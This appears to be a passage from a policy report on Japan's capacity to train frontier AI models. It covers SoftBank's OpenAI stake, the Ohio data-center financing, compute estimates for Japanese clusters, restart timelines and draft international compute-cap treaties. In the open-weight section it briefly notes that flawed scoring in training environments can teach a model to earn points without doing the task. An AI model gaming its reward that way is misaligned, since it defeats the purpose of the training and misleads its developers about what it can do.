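SoftBank's investment staff do receive updates on OpenAI's business conditions and operational progress, according to SoftBank Group's 2026 annual report. Such updates help an investor value its shares, but a Japanese engineer could not learn from them how to train a model.

Microsoft has much better access to OpenAI's technology than SoftBank does. It held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and a separate agreement gave it access to OpenAI's models through 2032, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Microsoft first invested in 2019, when OpenAI needed its money and computers, and used that position to negotiate rights to the technology. SoftBank invested when many others wanted to buy shares. Its February 2026 notice gives the price, payment dates and type of share, but mentions no technology licence.

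### What the Japanese joint venture provides

SoftBank and OpenAI also jointly own SB OAI Japan, a Tokyo company that opened in November 2025. OpenAI holds half, and the two SoftBank companies share the other half. The company sells "Crystal intelligence", a package of OpenAI's business products with help installing and adapting them, according to SoftBank Group (2025).

SoftBank Corp. is the first customer. It was testing an early version internally in November 2025, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing* (2025). In February, SoftBank Group's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said a service to help Japanese companies adopt AI would start that month, according to Adnkronos (2026).

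The joint venture, SB OAI Japan, could spread the use of frontier models in Japan, and its staff will learn how to connect them to a large company's systems. This work is commercially valuable, but it is reselling and consulting. OpenAI still trains the models and can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with two of its own in June 2026. OpenAI also owns half of the venture, which makes it an unlikely place for Japan to develop a rival.

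### The Ohio campus and the Stargate sites

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and others launched Stargate, a plan to build AI data centers across the United States. The goal is 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, and OpenAI planned to use some of SoftBank's investment to pay for Stargate, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI investment with $22.5B cash infusion* (2025).

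SoftBank does not own most of the Stargate sites. In Abilene, for example, Oracle supplies the computing to OpenAI. SB Energy has a larger role in Milam County, Texas, where it agreed to build and run a 1.2-gigawatt data center for OpenAI.

The Ohio campus would be several times larger. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 IT gigawatts there for 20 years, and SB Energy will build, own and operate the site, according to OpenAI (2026). The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028, and construction should continue until 2032. Those 800 megawatts alone would be nearly six times the capacity of Noetra's planned site, which is due to open the same year. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gives the lease as 10 years, but OpenAI's figure of 20 matches Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

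The site is in Pike County, around a former government plant that enriched uranium during the Cold War. SB Energy is building on private land and on federal land it leases from the US Department of Energy. OpenAI says the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews, financing and new power plants, so most of the 8 gigawatts is only planned.

Nvidia will supply all the AI computers and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It has agreed to support the financing of the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity. OpenAI would have to pay rent for decades, and SB Energy's lenders want to know that someone will pay if OpenAI can't. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses its payments, Nvidia will cover the shortfall between a guaranteed minimum and whatever SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a sale, up to a total of $105 billion. Constellation Research's *OpenAI,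 Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes these terms from Nvidia's filing.

### Japanese public money in Ohio

Japan is also helping to pay for the campus's electricity. SB Energy plans to build 10 gigawatts of power plants, including 9.2 gigawatts that burn natural gas. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy and Power America’s AI* (2026).

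The money comes under a 2025 trade deal in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Under the two governments' memorandum, the US president chooses the projects, and Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money. Japan can refuse, but Washington can respond by raising tariffs. The two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90%.

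At ¥159 to the dollar, the rate implied by SoftBank's latest results, $33.3 billion is about ¥5.3 trillion. That is twice what the Japanese state had given Rapidus by June 2026 and over five times the maximum it plans to give Noetra. The comparison is a little unfair because Japan expects to get this money back, whereas it is paying for Noetra's work outright. Still, Japan's largest financial contribution to AI infrastructure is for power plants in Ohio, and the memorandum gives Japan no share of the computing they will support.

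### Who would have to agree to help Japan?

SoftBank's position could in principle help Japan obtain OpenAI's technology, time on the Ohio computers, or money. Different people control each of these, and only the money falls mainly under Japanese law.

| What Japan might want | Who would have to agree | Main laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model parameters or training methods | OpenAI's directors and the OpenAI Foundation; the US government if it required a licence | Delaware company law, California charity law, US export controls |
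| Priority use of the Ohio computers | OpenAI and SB Energy; Nvidia if OpenAI defaulted; the US government if it restricted foreign use | US contract law, the federal land lease, US export controls |
| Cash from the OpenAI shares | SoftBank's directors and a buyer; possibly OpenAI and SoftBank's lenders | Japanese company law, US securities law, SoftBank's loan contracts |

### Could SoftBank obtain OpenAI's models?

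OpenAI has strong commercial reasons not to give a Japanese company a frontier model's parameters. The company could run the model, train it further or lose it to thieves, and OpenAI could not take the copy back.

The US government could also object, for example by reviving its abandoned 2025 rule on exporting the parameters of closed models. CFIUS, a US committee, can review foreign investments in companies with critical technology when the investor gets a board seat or unpublished technical information. SoftBank has no such rights, which has probably made its investment easier to approve. Asking for OpenAI's training methods now might trigger a new review.

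More realistically, OpenAI could run its models on SoftBank's computers in Japan while keeping control of the parameters. Japanese customers could then keep sensitive data in the country, but OpenAI could still end the service. OpenAI also publishes some open-weight models, which the Swallow group in Tokyo has already adapted. Any developer can download these, so access to them doesn't depend on SoftBank's investment in OpenAI.

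SoftBank can learn more from its own work in Ohio. Few companies have built a data center of even one gigawatt, and SB Energy will have to plan the power supply, cooling and construction of several at once. SoftBank could use that experience at its sites in Sakai and Tomakomai without needing anything from OpenAI. Nvidia and OpenAI also plan to publish what they learn about keeping large clusters running. But SB Energy's staff are mostly in the United States, and building a data center doesn't teach a company how to train a model in it.

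### Could Japan use the computers in Ohio?

A small part of the campus would be very large by Japanese standards. By the same power estimate as for Noetra's cluster, 8 IT gigawatts would run this many of Nvidia's Rubin chips:

8,000,000 kW ÷ (2.3 kW × 1.82) ≈ 1.9 million chips

8,000,000 kW ÷ (1.8 kW × 1.82) ≈ 2.4 million chips

Noetra's planned 27,500 chips would take up 1.1% to 1.4% of that. The finished campus will probably use newer chips, but the proportions would be similar for any generation.

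SB Energy cannot offer even this small share without OpenAI's consent, because it has promised the capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI says it needs the site for frontier training and growing customer demand. It might rent a few thousand chips to a Japanese company at a good price, but it would have little reason to help a competitor train a frontier model.

If OpenAI failed, the guarantee would let Nvidia choose to take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, begin a sale, let the lease end, or delay the decision for up to a year. Constellation Research reports that Nvidia also has an option on the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. A Japanese company could bid for the empty space, but SoftBank could not reserve it for one on its own.

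The US government has its own interest in the campus. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026) describes the project as a way to help the United States win the AI race and potentially strengthen national defense. During emergencies, the project must reduce its electricity use or supply backup power to the grid. The department is the landlord for part of the site, and federal law lets the president put defense orders ahead of private ones, so a Japanese training run would have the lowest priority in a crisis.

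Japan's best chance of access would be to negotiate before construction. SoftBank could reserve a few percent of its next American site for Japanese customers, or METI could ask for this when SoftBank next wants a subsidy. Japanese engineers would get useful practice on large clusters. But the computers would be in the United States, where the government could cut off the Japanese user or prevent the finished model from leaving the country, so they would be an unreliable backup for a project that the US might oppose.

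### Could SoftBank bring the money home?

SoftBank's stake is very large compared with Japan's public spending on AI models. At OpenAI's November valuation:

13% × $1.25 trillion ≈ $162 billion ≈ ¥26 trillion

SoftBank's stake is worth about 26 times the ¥1 trillion maximum that the state may spend on Noetra. SoftBank could match that maximum by selling 4% of the stake. Selling 8% would cover even the higher estimate of Rapidus' funding gap, which is close to ¥2 trillion.

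The figure in SoftBank's own accounts is lower. SoftBank valued the shares it held at the end of September at $99.6 billion, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026). Adding the final $10 billion payment gives about $110 billion, which is consistent with OpenAI's earlier valuation of $852 billion. At that value, SoftBank would have to sell about 6% of its stake to match Noetra's maximum.

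OpenAI's value could also fall. Reuters reported that OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion before settling for $1.25 trillion. *Softbank-Aktie* (2026), a German investor report from early December, put OpenAI's revenue about 20% below plan. But even if the November valuation halved, SoftBank's stake would be worth 13 times Noetra's maximum. Japan's problem is getting SoftBank to sell shares and spend the money in Japan.

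#### Turning shares into cash

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, describes the autumn funding round as a bridge to a stock market listing. To sell its shares before then, SoftBank has to find a private buyer and may need OpenAI's permission.

A listing would make selling much easier. SoftBank's preferred shares would automatically become common shares, which it could sell on the market. But early investors usually have to wait about six months after a listing to sell, and a very large sale would push down the price of SoftBank's remaining shares.

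SoftBank could borrow against the shares instead, but its lenders have been wary. In spring 2026 it sought a $10 billion loan backed by its OpenAI stake, then cut its target to $6 billion after some lenders questioned the valuation, according to The Next Web. It eventually raised $10 billion. According to Singh, the formal collateral is a cash account, not the shares. If the shares fall far enough, SoftBank may have to add cash or repay the loan.

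#### The claims of SoftBank's lenders

SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge facility, a temporary credit line, in March 2026, mainly for its OpenAI investment, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It used the facility for the first two payments and money from a September bond sale for the third. It has since repaid the bridge loans, partly with longer-term debt. In September about 20 banks also agreed to lend it $11.87 billion for two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).

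SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) lists ¥24.7 trillion ($154 billion) of interest-bearing debt for SoftBank and its subsidiaries at the end of March. That is almost as much as the OpenAI stake is worth at the November valuation. The total overstates the pressure on the parent because it includes the debt of subsidiaries such as SoftBank Corp., which can repay it from their own income. But the group's finance costs came to ¥772 billion in one year. At that rate, it pays its lenders about as much in 16 months as the state may spend on Noetra in five years.

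SoftBank has also borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm. With a margin loan like this, the borrower has to add collateral or repay early if the shares fall too far. Arm's and OpenAI's values both depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI, so SoftBank could face demands from several lenders at once when its holdings were hard to sell.

SoftBank also limits its own borrowing, aiming to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. A hypothetical company with holdings of $100 billion and net debt of $20 billion has a ratio of 20%. If it sells $5 billion of shares to repay debt, the ratio falls to about 16%. If it gives the $5 billion to a national project and gets no asset in return, the ratio rises to about 21%. If instead the value of its holdings falls to $70 billion, the ratio rises to about 29% without any new borrowing.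 SoftBank's finance staff will therefore want to use the proceeds of a share sale to repay debt, especially when markets are weak.

#### The losses of autumn 2026

SoftBank lost ¥1.115 trillion ($7 billion) between July and September 2026, more than Noetra can receive from the state in five years. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) describes a $3.7 billion charge for changes to SoftBank's orders of power equipment for American data centers. The company had reserved far more turbines than it could use, according to the Wall Street Journal. Falls in the value of its investments accounted for part of the remaining loss.

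Goto said after the results that this was not the time to invest aggressively. SoftBank's shares had lost more than half their value since June and fell by as much as 16.58% on November 20, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

SoftBank could still afford to help Japan. The group had ¥5.4 trillion of cash at the end of March, though it needs much of that to repay bonds and run its subsidiaries. Investing ¥1 trillion over five years would cost ¥200 billion a year, about a quarter of its annual finance costs. It could probably pay that without selling any OpenAI shares, if its directors thought the investment worthwhile.

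Japanese law requires those directors to act in the company's interest. They can invest in Noetra or a Japanese data center if they expect a return, but shareholders could sue them for giving the company's money away. The Japanese government has no general power to order such investments, but it could make them more attractive by sharing the cost or promising to buy computing time. Son would have a great deal of influence over the decision, since he is also SoftBank's largest shareholder.

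### Japan's link to the frontier, or an American investment?

SoftBank is arguably Japan's link to the frontier. No other Japanese company has as large a stake in a leading laboratory, and OpenAI will depend on SB Energy for one of its most important sites. SoftBank Corp. is also a core member of Noetra. If OpenAI continues to grow, SoftBank could become the only Japanese company able to pay for a very large cluster without waiting for parliament to approve a budget.

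SoftBank's spending so far fits better with the view that it is a private investor strengthening American capacity. It has put the equivalent of about ¥10 trillion into OpenAI. The former Sharp factory in Sakai, its main site for a new data center in Japan, cost about ¥100 billion, or 1% of that, though the equipment will cost much more. SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares and part of its stake in T-Mobile, an American phone company, to pay for more investments like the one in OpenAI. Son said in the Energy Department's announcement that the Ohio partnership "strengthens America's AI leadership".

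SoftBank also has a conflict of interest. If a Japanese developer took customers from OpenAI, SoftBank could lose money on its OpenAI shares, its joint venture in Tokyo and possibly its tenant in Ohio. It can comfortably support Noetra while Noetra concentrates on robots and factories, but it might be less willing to pay for a Japanese model that competed directly with ChatGPT.

For now, SoftBank is therefore better described as an investor. Its OpenAI stake adds little to Japan's latent capacity, because Japan can't count on access to OpenAI's technology or computers, and SoftBank has not yet promised Japan any of the proceeds from selling the stake. If OpenAI went public, the government would have a good opportunity to ask for some of them. METI could offer to match whatever SoftBank invested in Japanese data centers from its share sales, on condition that a national project had first use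 of the computers in an emergency.

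## How large a training run could Japan mount, and how soon?

Japan's fastest existing cluster could do about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 90 days. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so Japan may be closer to a useful run than the size of American data centers suggests. From mid-2028, Noetra's cluster could do about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

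### How much computation does a frontier run take?

The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

The computation behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If that growth has continued for the 17 months since Grok 4, the largest run today would be:

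5 × 10²⁶ × 5^(17/12) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With fourfold or sixfold annual growth, the result is 3.6 × 10²⁷ or 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a run on the trend line would cost about $2.9 billion. The hardware for such a run already exists. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, but no company is known to have used that much on one model.

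On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a much lower figure for his company. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These include models that advanced the frontier, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread.

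The word "most" allows for the strongest models to have used more. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's next large model would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. He is an outsider, but his guesses are consistent with the disclosure. The best model has not always come from the largest training run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

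Japan's capacity can be compared with two sizes of training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP can produce a model at or near the frontier if the developer has Anthropic's methods, while the largest run that the trend implies is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower figure is the better guide to what a capable model requires, but Anthropic has not published its methods, so a Japanese team would probably need several times 10²⁶ FLOP for the same result.

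By mid-2028, the trend would put the largest training run at about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 3 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10²⁹. That seems too high, because finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Hyperion could do about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, so a sensible high estimate for 2028 is between 1.2 × 10²⁸ and 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

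The lower compute threshold may not rise at all. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run, because research keeps making training more efficient.

### What Japan's clusters could do in 90 days

A run of 90 days is realistic. Outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months, according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. For ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 chips at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, the total is:

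6,128 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

SoftBank's cluster of 4,000 Blackwells, the largest private one in Japan with published figures, has a peak of about 9 exaflops and could do 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia lists its Rubin chip at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so Noetra's cluster could do:

27,500 × 4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

All of these figures use 16-bit speeds without sparsity, which are easy to confuse with speeds that include it. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives 360 petaflops for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. That appears to include sparsity, so the figure to compare with Rubin's 4 × 10¹⁵ is half as large, 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

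| Cluster | 16-bit peak | FLOP in 90 days | Share of the low mark | Share of the high mark for its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 6.1 exaflops | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 19% | 0.4% |
| SoftBank's 4,000 Blackwells | 9 exaflops | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 28% | 0.6% |
| Both, linked, with 15% lost | 15 exaflops | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 40% | 0.8% |
| All the main public GPU machines and SoftBank's, with nothing lost | 32 exaflops | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% | 2% |
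| Noetra, from mid-2028 | 110 exaflops | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 340% | 0.5–3% |

Noetra would gain more than the other clusters from training in 8-bit arithmetic. Older Nvidia chips run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but Rubin runs 4.4 times as fast, which would raise Noetra's total to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the same utilisation. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit, so the method works. But American laboratories can use it too, and 8-bit operations are less precise, so Noetra's 16-bit figure is a fairer comparison with past runs.

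Japan could also train for longer. Epoch AI puts the useful limit at about nine months, because a team that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. In nine months, SoftBank's cluster could do 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the low mark, and Noetra's could do 10²⁷.

These totals assume that the final run has the whole cluster to itself. Before that run, a developer must test designs and data on smaller models, and it usually trains several models that it never releases. Final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Noetra divided its computing time the same way, a full year on its cluster would leave about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for final runs. A follower can run fewer experiments because others have already shown what works, but a team attempting its first large run will waste some computation.

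The leading laboratories can afford far more failures. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than the Japanese state may spend on Noetra in five years.

### What slow links between sites cost

Japan's main machines could in theory reach the low mark together in 90 days, but much of that computation would be lost because the machines are in different places. ABCI connects to outside networks at 400 gigabits per second through SINET6, Japan's academic network, according to Takano and colleagues. The network adapters on its GPUs have a combined capacity about 3,000 times as high.

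Suppose ABCI and SoftBank's cluster trained one model with 500 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, which is about what they could manage in 90 days. Each site would work on its own share of the text. After every step, the sites would have to exchange their proposed changes to all the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits:

(8 × 10¹²) ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 20 seconds

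If a training step covers 16 million tokens, the arithmetic takes only about 8 seconds. Even if the sites sent data while they calculated, they would run at 40% of their combined speed, slower than SoftBank's cluster alone.

Engineers can avoid most of this loss by having the sites exchange data less often. Each site could take 50 steps by itself before the two combined their results. The exchange would then take 20 seconds after every 400 seconds of work, or about 5% of the time. Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. The two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns a little less from each token. The 15% loss in the table is a rough allowance for both the exchange time and the reduced learning.

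Pooling clusters has worked for frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But each company used one set of software and controlled every site, whereas Japan would be joining two generations of chips with different owners. Including the smaller machines would add complications for little gain, since RIKYU, for example, would contribute at most 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

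A dedicated fibre link between ABCI and SoftBank's cluster would cost very little compared with the GPUs. At 4 terabits per second, the sites could exchange a terabyte in 2 seconds and train almost as one machine. Engineers could test the link with ordinary projects years before anyone needed it for a large run.

### Three restart times

The time to restart depends mainly on where the chips come from. The estimates below count from the day Japan decides to go ahead. They include three months for the main run and another two to three for reinforcement learning and testing. They also assume the first attempt works, which is optimistic for a team that has never trained at this scale.

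| Route | Wait before training starts | FLOP in 90 days | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machines | 1–3 months | 2–4 × 10²⁵ | 6–9 months |
| New foreign chips in a new data center | About 24 months | 3.4 × 10²⁶ for an order of Noetra's size | About 2.5 years |
| New foreign chips in a building that already has power | 8–12 months | The same | 13–18 months |
| Japanese-made chips | 5–7 years | About 10²⁶ with 8,000 chips as fast as Rubin | 5.5–7.5 years |

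#### Existing machines

METI could probably free most of ABCI within weeks, though SoftBank's cluster might take longer. The team would also need prepared data and tested training code. If it had neither, preparation could take longer than the run itself. Keeping cleaned training text and working code ready on ABCI would therefore save more time than buying a few hundred extra GPUs.

From June 2028, Noetra's cluster will also be in place, so Japan could start a run of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one to three months instead of waiting two years for the hardware. No other planned change would shorten Japan's restart time as much.

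#### New foreign chips

Noetra is the best Japanese example of how long it takes to open a new cluster. If it keeps to its schedule, its cluster will open two years after METI's June 2026 award.

Noetra's 24-month schedule seems long for a 140-megawatt site. Companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers, which are seven times as large, in about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI. Nine of Noetra's 24 months will pass before construction begins, so a government that wanted to move faster could save some time by ordering the chips and preparing the site in parallel. xAI was much faster in 2024, when it installed its first 100,000 GPUs in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days.

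Japan is unlikely to match the speed of xAI, which had Nvidia's full cooperation and brought in gas turbines for power. With an empty building, a working substation and a willing supplier, a reasonable estimate is eight to twelve months, most of it spent waiting for chips. If Nvidia refused to sell or the US government blocked the sale, Japan could not take this route, even with buildings ready.

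#### Japanese-made chips

This route is slow because several long jobs depend on each other. Rapidus' high-performance design kit is due around 2028, so an accelerator design would probably be finished in 2029. The first chips would then need 6 to 12 months of testing and correction. Rapidus would also have to raise its output while another team connected the chips to memory and got the training software working. If all of this went well, training could start around 2032. Preferred Networks spent about four years on its first MN-Core, a simpler chip made by an experienced foundry.

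Japan needs a finished accelerator design more urgently than a large plant, because a run that reaches the low mark in 90 days would need only about 8,000 accelerators as fast as Nvidia's Rubin. Even with a poor yield, at 0.5 defects per cm², Rapidus' initial capacity of 6,000 wafers a month could supply the processor dies in a little over two months. If the Japanese chips were half as fast, it would take about four and a half months.

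Memory could still stop the project. If each accelerator had eight stacks of HBM, the cluster would need 64,000 stacks, a small order for South Korean manufacturers or Micron. But a government that had persuaded Nvidia to stop selling to Japan might persuade these suppliers to stop too. A Japanese replacement for HBM is five years away or more, so at worst the wait could last well into the 2030s.

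### What could shorten the wait?

#### Starting from an open-weight model

A Japanese team could skip pretraining by downloading a foreign model and improving it with reinforcement learning. The gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, and it attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's similar index, so 22 points equals roughly a year and a half of progress.

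The gain would be smaller today because the developers of the best open models have already used reinforcement learning on them. The method also takes a lot of preparation, because Japan would have to build its own training environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of them, and a mistake in the scoring can teach a model to earn points without doing the task.

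Building on a foreign open model is the fastest way for Japan to get a strong model, and ABCI is large enough for it. But the starting point would be China's best open model or something similar, which is well behind the American leaders. Japan would also need another foreign release for its next model.

#### Better algorithms

More efficient training has the same effect as more chips. In September 2026 the American start-up Magic matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The run used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-3, and cost around $0.5 million. A run ten times larger then beat every public open-weight base model at predicting text. ABCI could complete that larger run in about eight days.

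A Japanese developer would have to discover such methods, hire someone who knew them, or wait for publication. It might also struggle to recognise a good method. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help much only in large runs. The largest Japanese run with published figures took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A team that has only worked at that size cannot be sure which techniques will help at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is another reason for Japan to pay for a practice run of intermediate size.

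It is also unclear how much of the recent progress another developer could copy. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The forum writer gw thinks OpenAI may simply have fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of research at once and started using chips it already had. If so, part of the gain came from hardware that Japan doesn't have.

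#### Renting computers abroad

With enough money, a developer could mount a large run more than a year sooner. Doing 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, for a total of 69 million GPU-hours. At ¥1,000 per GPU-hour, a plausible price in 2024, that would cost ¥69 billion, about 7% of the maximum state support for Noetra.

Finding that many chips in one place would be harder than paying for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI held only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but much of the rest is busy with other customers' work. Computing capacity is also concentrated in the United States, which has received 72% of it since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

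Renting would give Japanese engineers experience with a large cluster, and probably a good model, within months of signing a contract. But it would leave no hardware in Japan, and the cloud company or the US government could stop the run halfway through. The developer could limit the damage by copying the partly trained model to Japan every day, as long as US rules allowed the export. Renting is clearly the best shortcut if the US government supports the run, but would be close to useless if it opposes the run.

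#### AI systems that do research

Japanese developers can already use Claude and GPT models to write training code, find bugs and plan experiments. This would help most with running large clusters, Japan's weakest area, because few of its engineers have done it. Globaia reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributes about 80% of the increase to AI. METR would not be surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times. For now, AI mainly assists researchers and cannot do the most important parts of the work alone.

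Japan would probably gain less than Anthropic because the best models are available only inside the companies that built them. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186 on the company's own index, compared with 179 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model available to customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones, and they could withdraw access. A Japanese team that relied on these models would be safer if it also kept a good open-weight model running on its own machines.

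If AI help with research doubled the speed of a six-month preparation, Japan would save three months on its existing machines. It would save very little on Noetra's route, where most of the two years goes on contracts, construction and deliveries. AI's effect could soon become much larger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027, according to Lorica. If those methods reached Japan, the 6,128 GPUs in ABCI might be enough to train a model that would need a cluster of Noetra's size today.

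## What would an agreement to forgo frontier training leave in place?

A cap on the size of training runs would leave nearly all of Japan's capacity in place. But under the strictest published draft, inspectors would monitor every large cluster in the country, Rapidus might have to stop developing its manufacturing process, and Japan would have to surrender its clusters and chipmaking equipment if it withdrew. Neither kind of agreement exists yet.

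### A cap on training or control of the chips

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft written with Andrea Miotti, takes the milder approach. Its main provision bans developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap that the parties would raise in steps. Such a cap would slow AI progress without stopping it, because developers could still improve their data and algorithms.

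Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft limits chips as well as training, and measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100.

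| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved techniques only, with written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a chip cluster | Over 16 H100-equivalents, or over 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory | Registration within 120 days, in a monitored facility |
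| Making AI chips | Any amount | Monitoring from the wafer to the data center; production stops where this is impossible |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster at the limit to the computers in a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the owner of a smaller cluster could not realistically break the training ban.

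The United States and China would initially make up the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and each would have a veto. Japan could join the agreement without getting a seat.

Most proposals fall between these two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would cap chip production. Only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. If governments reached an agreement, they would therefore be more likely to count and inspect Japan's clusters than to move them.

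### Applying the drafts to Japan

The table uses 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a mild cap, the figure California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses to define a frontier model. Training times assume 40% utilisation.

| Asset | Deciding number | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | About 6,100 H100-equivalents | Allowed; a 90-day run stays below the cap | Monitored; would reach the 10²⁴ ban in 4.8 days |
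| SoftBank's 4,000 Blackwells | About 9,100 H100-equivalents | Allowed; a 90-day run stays below the cap | Monitored; would reach the ban in 3.2 days |
| Smaller private clouds | Over 16 H100-equivalents, some probably under 1,000 | Allowed | Monitored; some chips would have to move |
| Noetra's planned cluster | About 111,000 H100-equivalents | Limited; would reach the cap in 26 days | Monitored; would reach the ban in 6.3 hours |
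| Models from GENIAC and other Japanese teams | Up to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Existing models allowed; new runs of the largest size closed |
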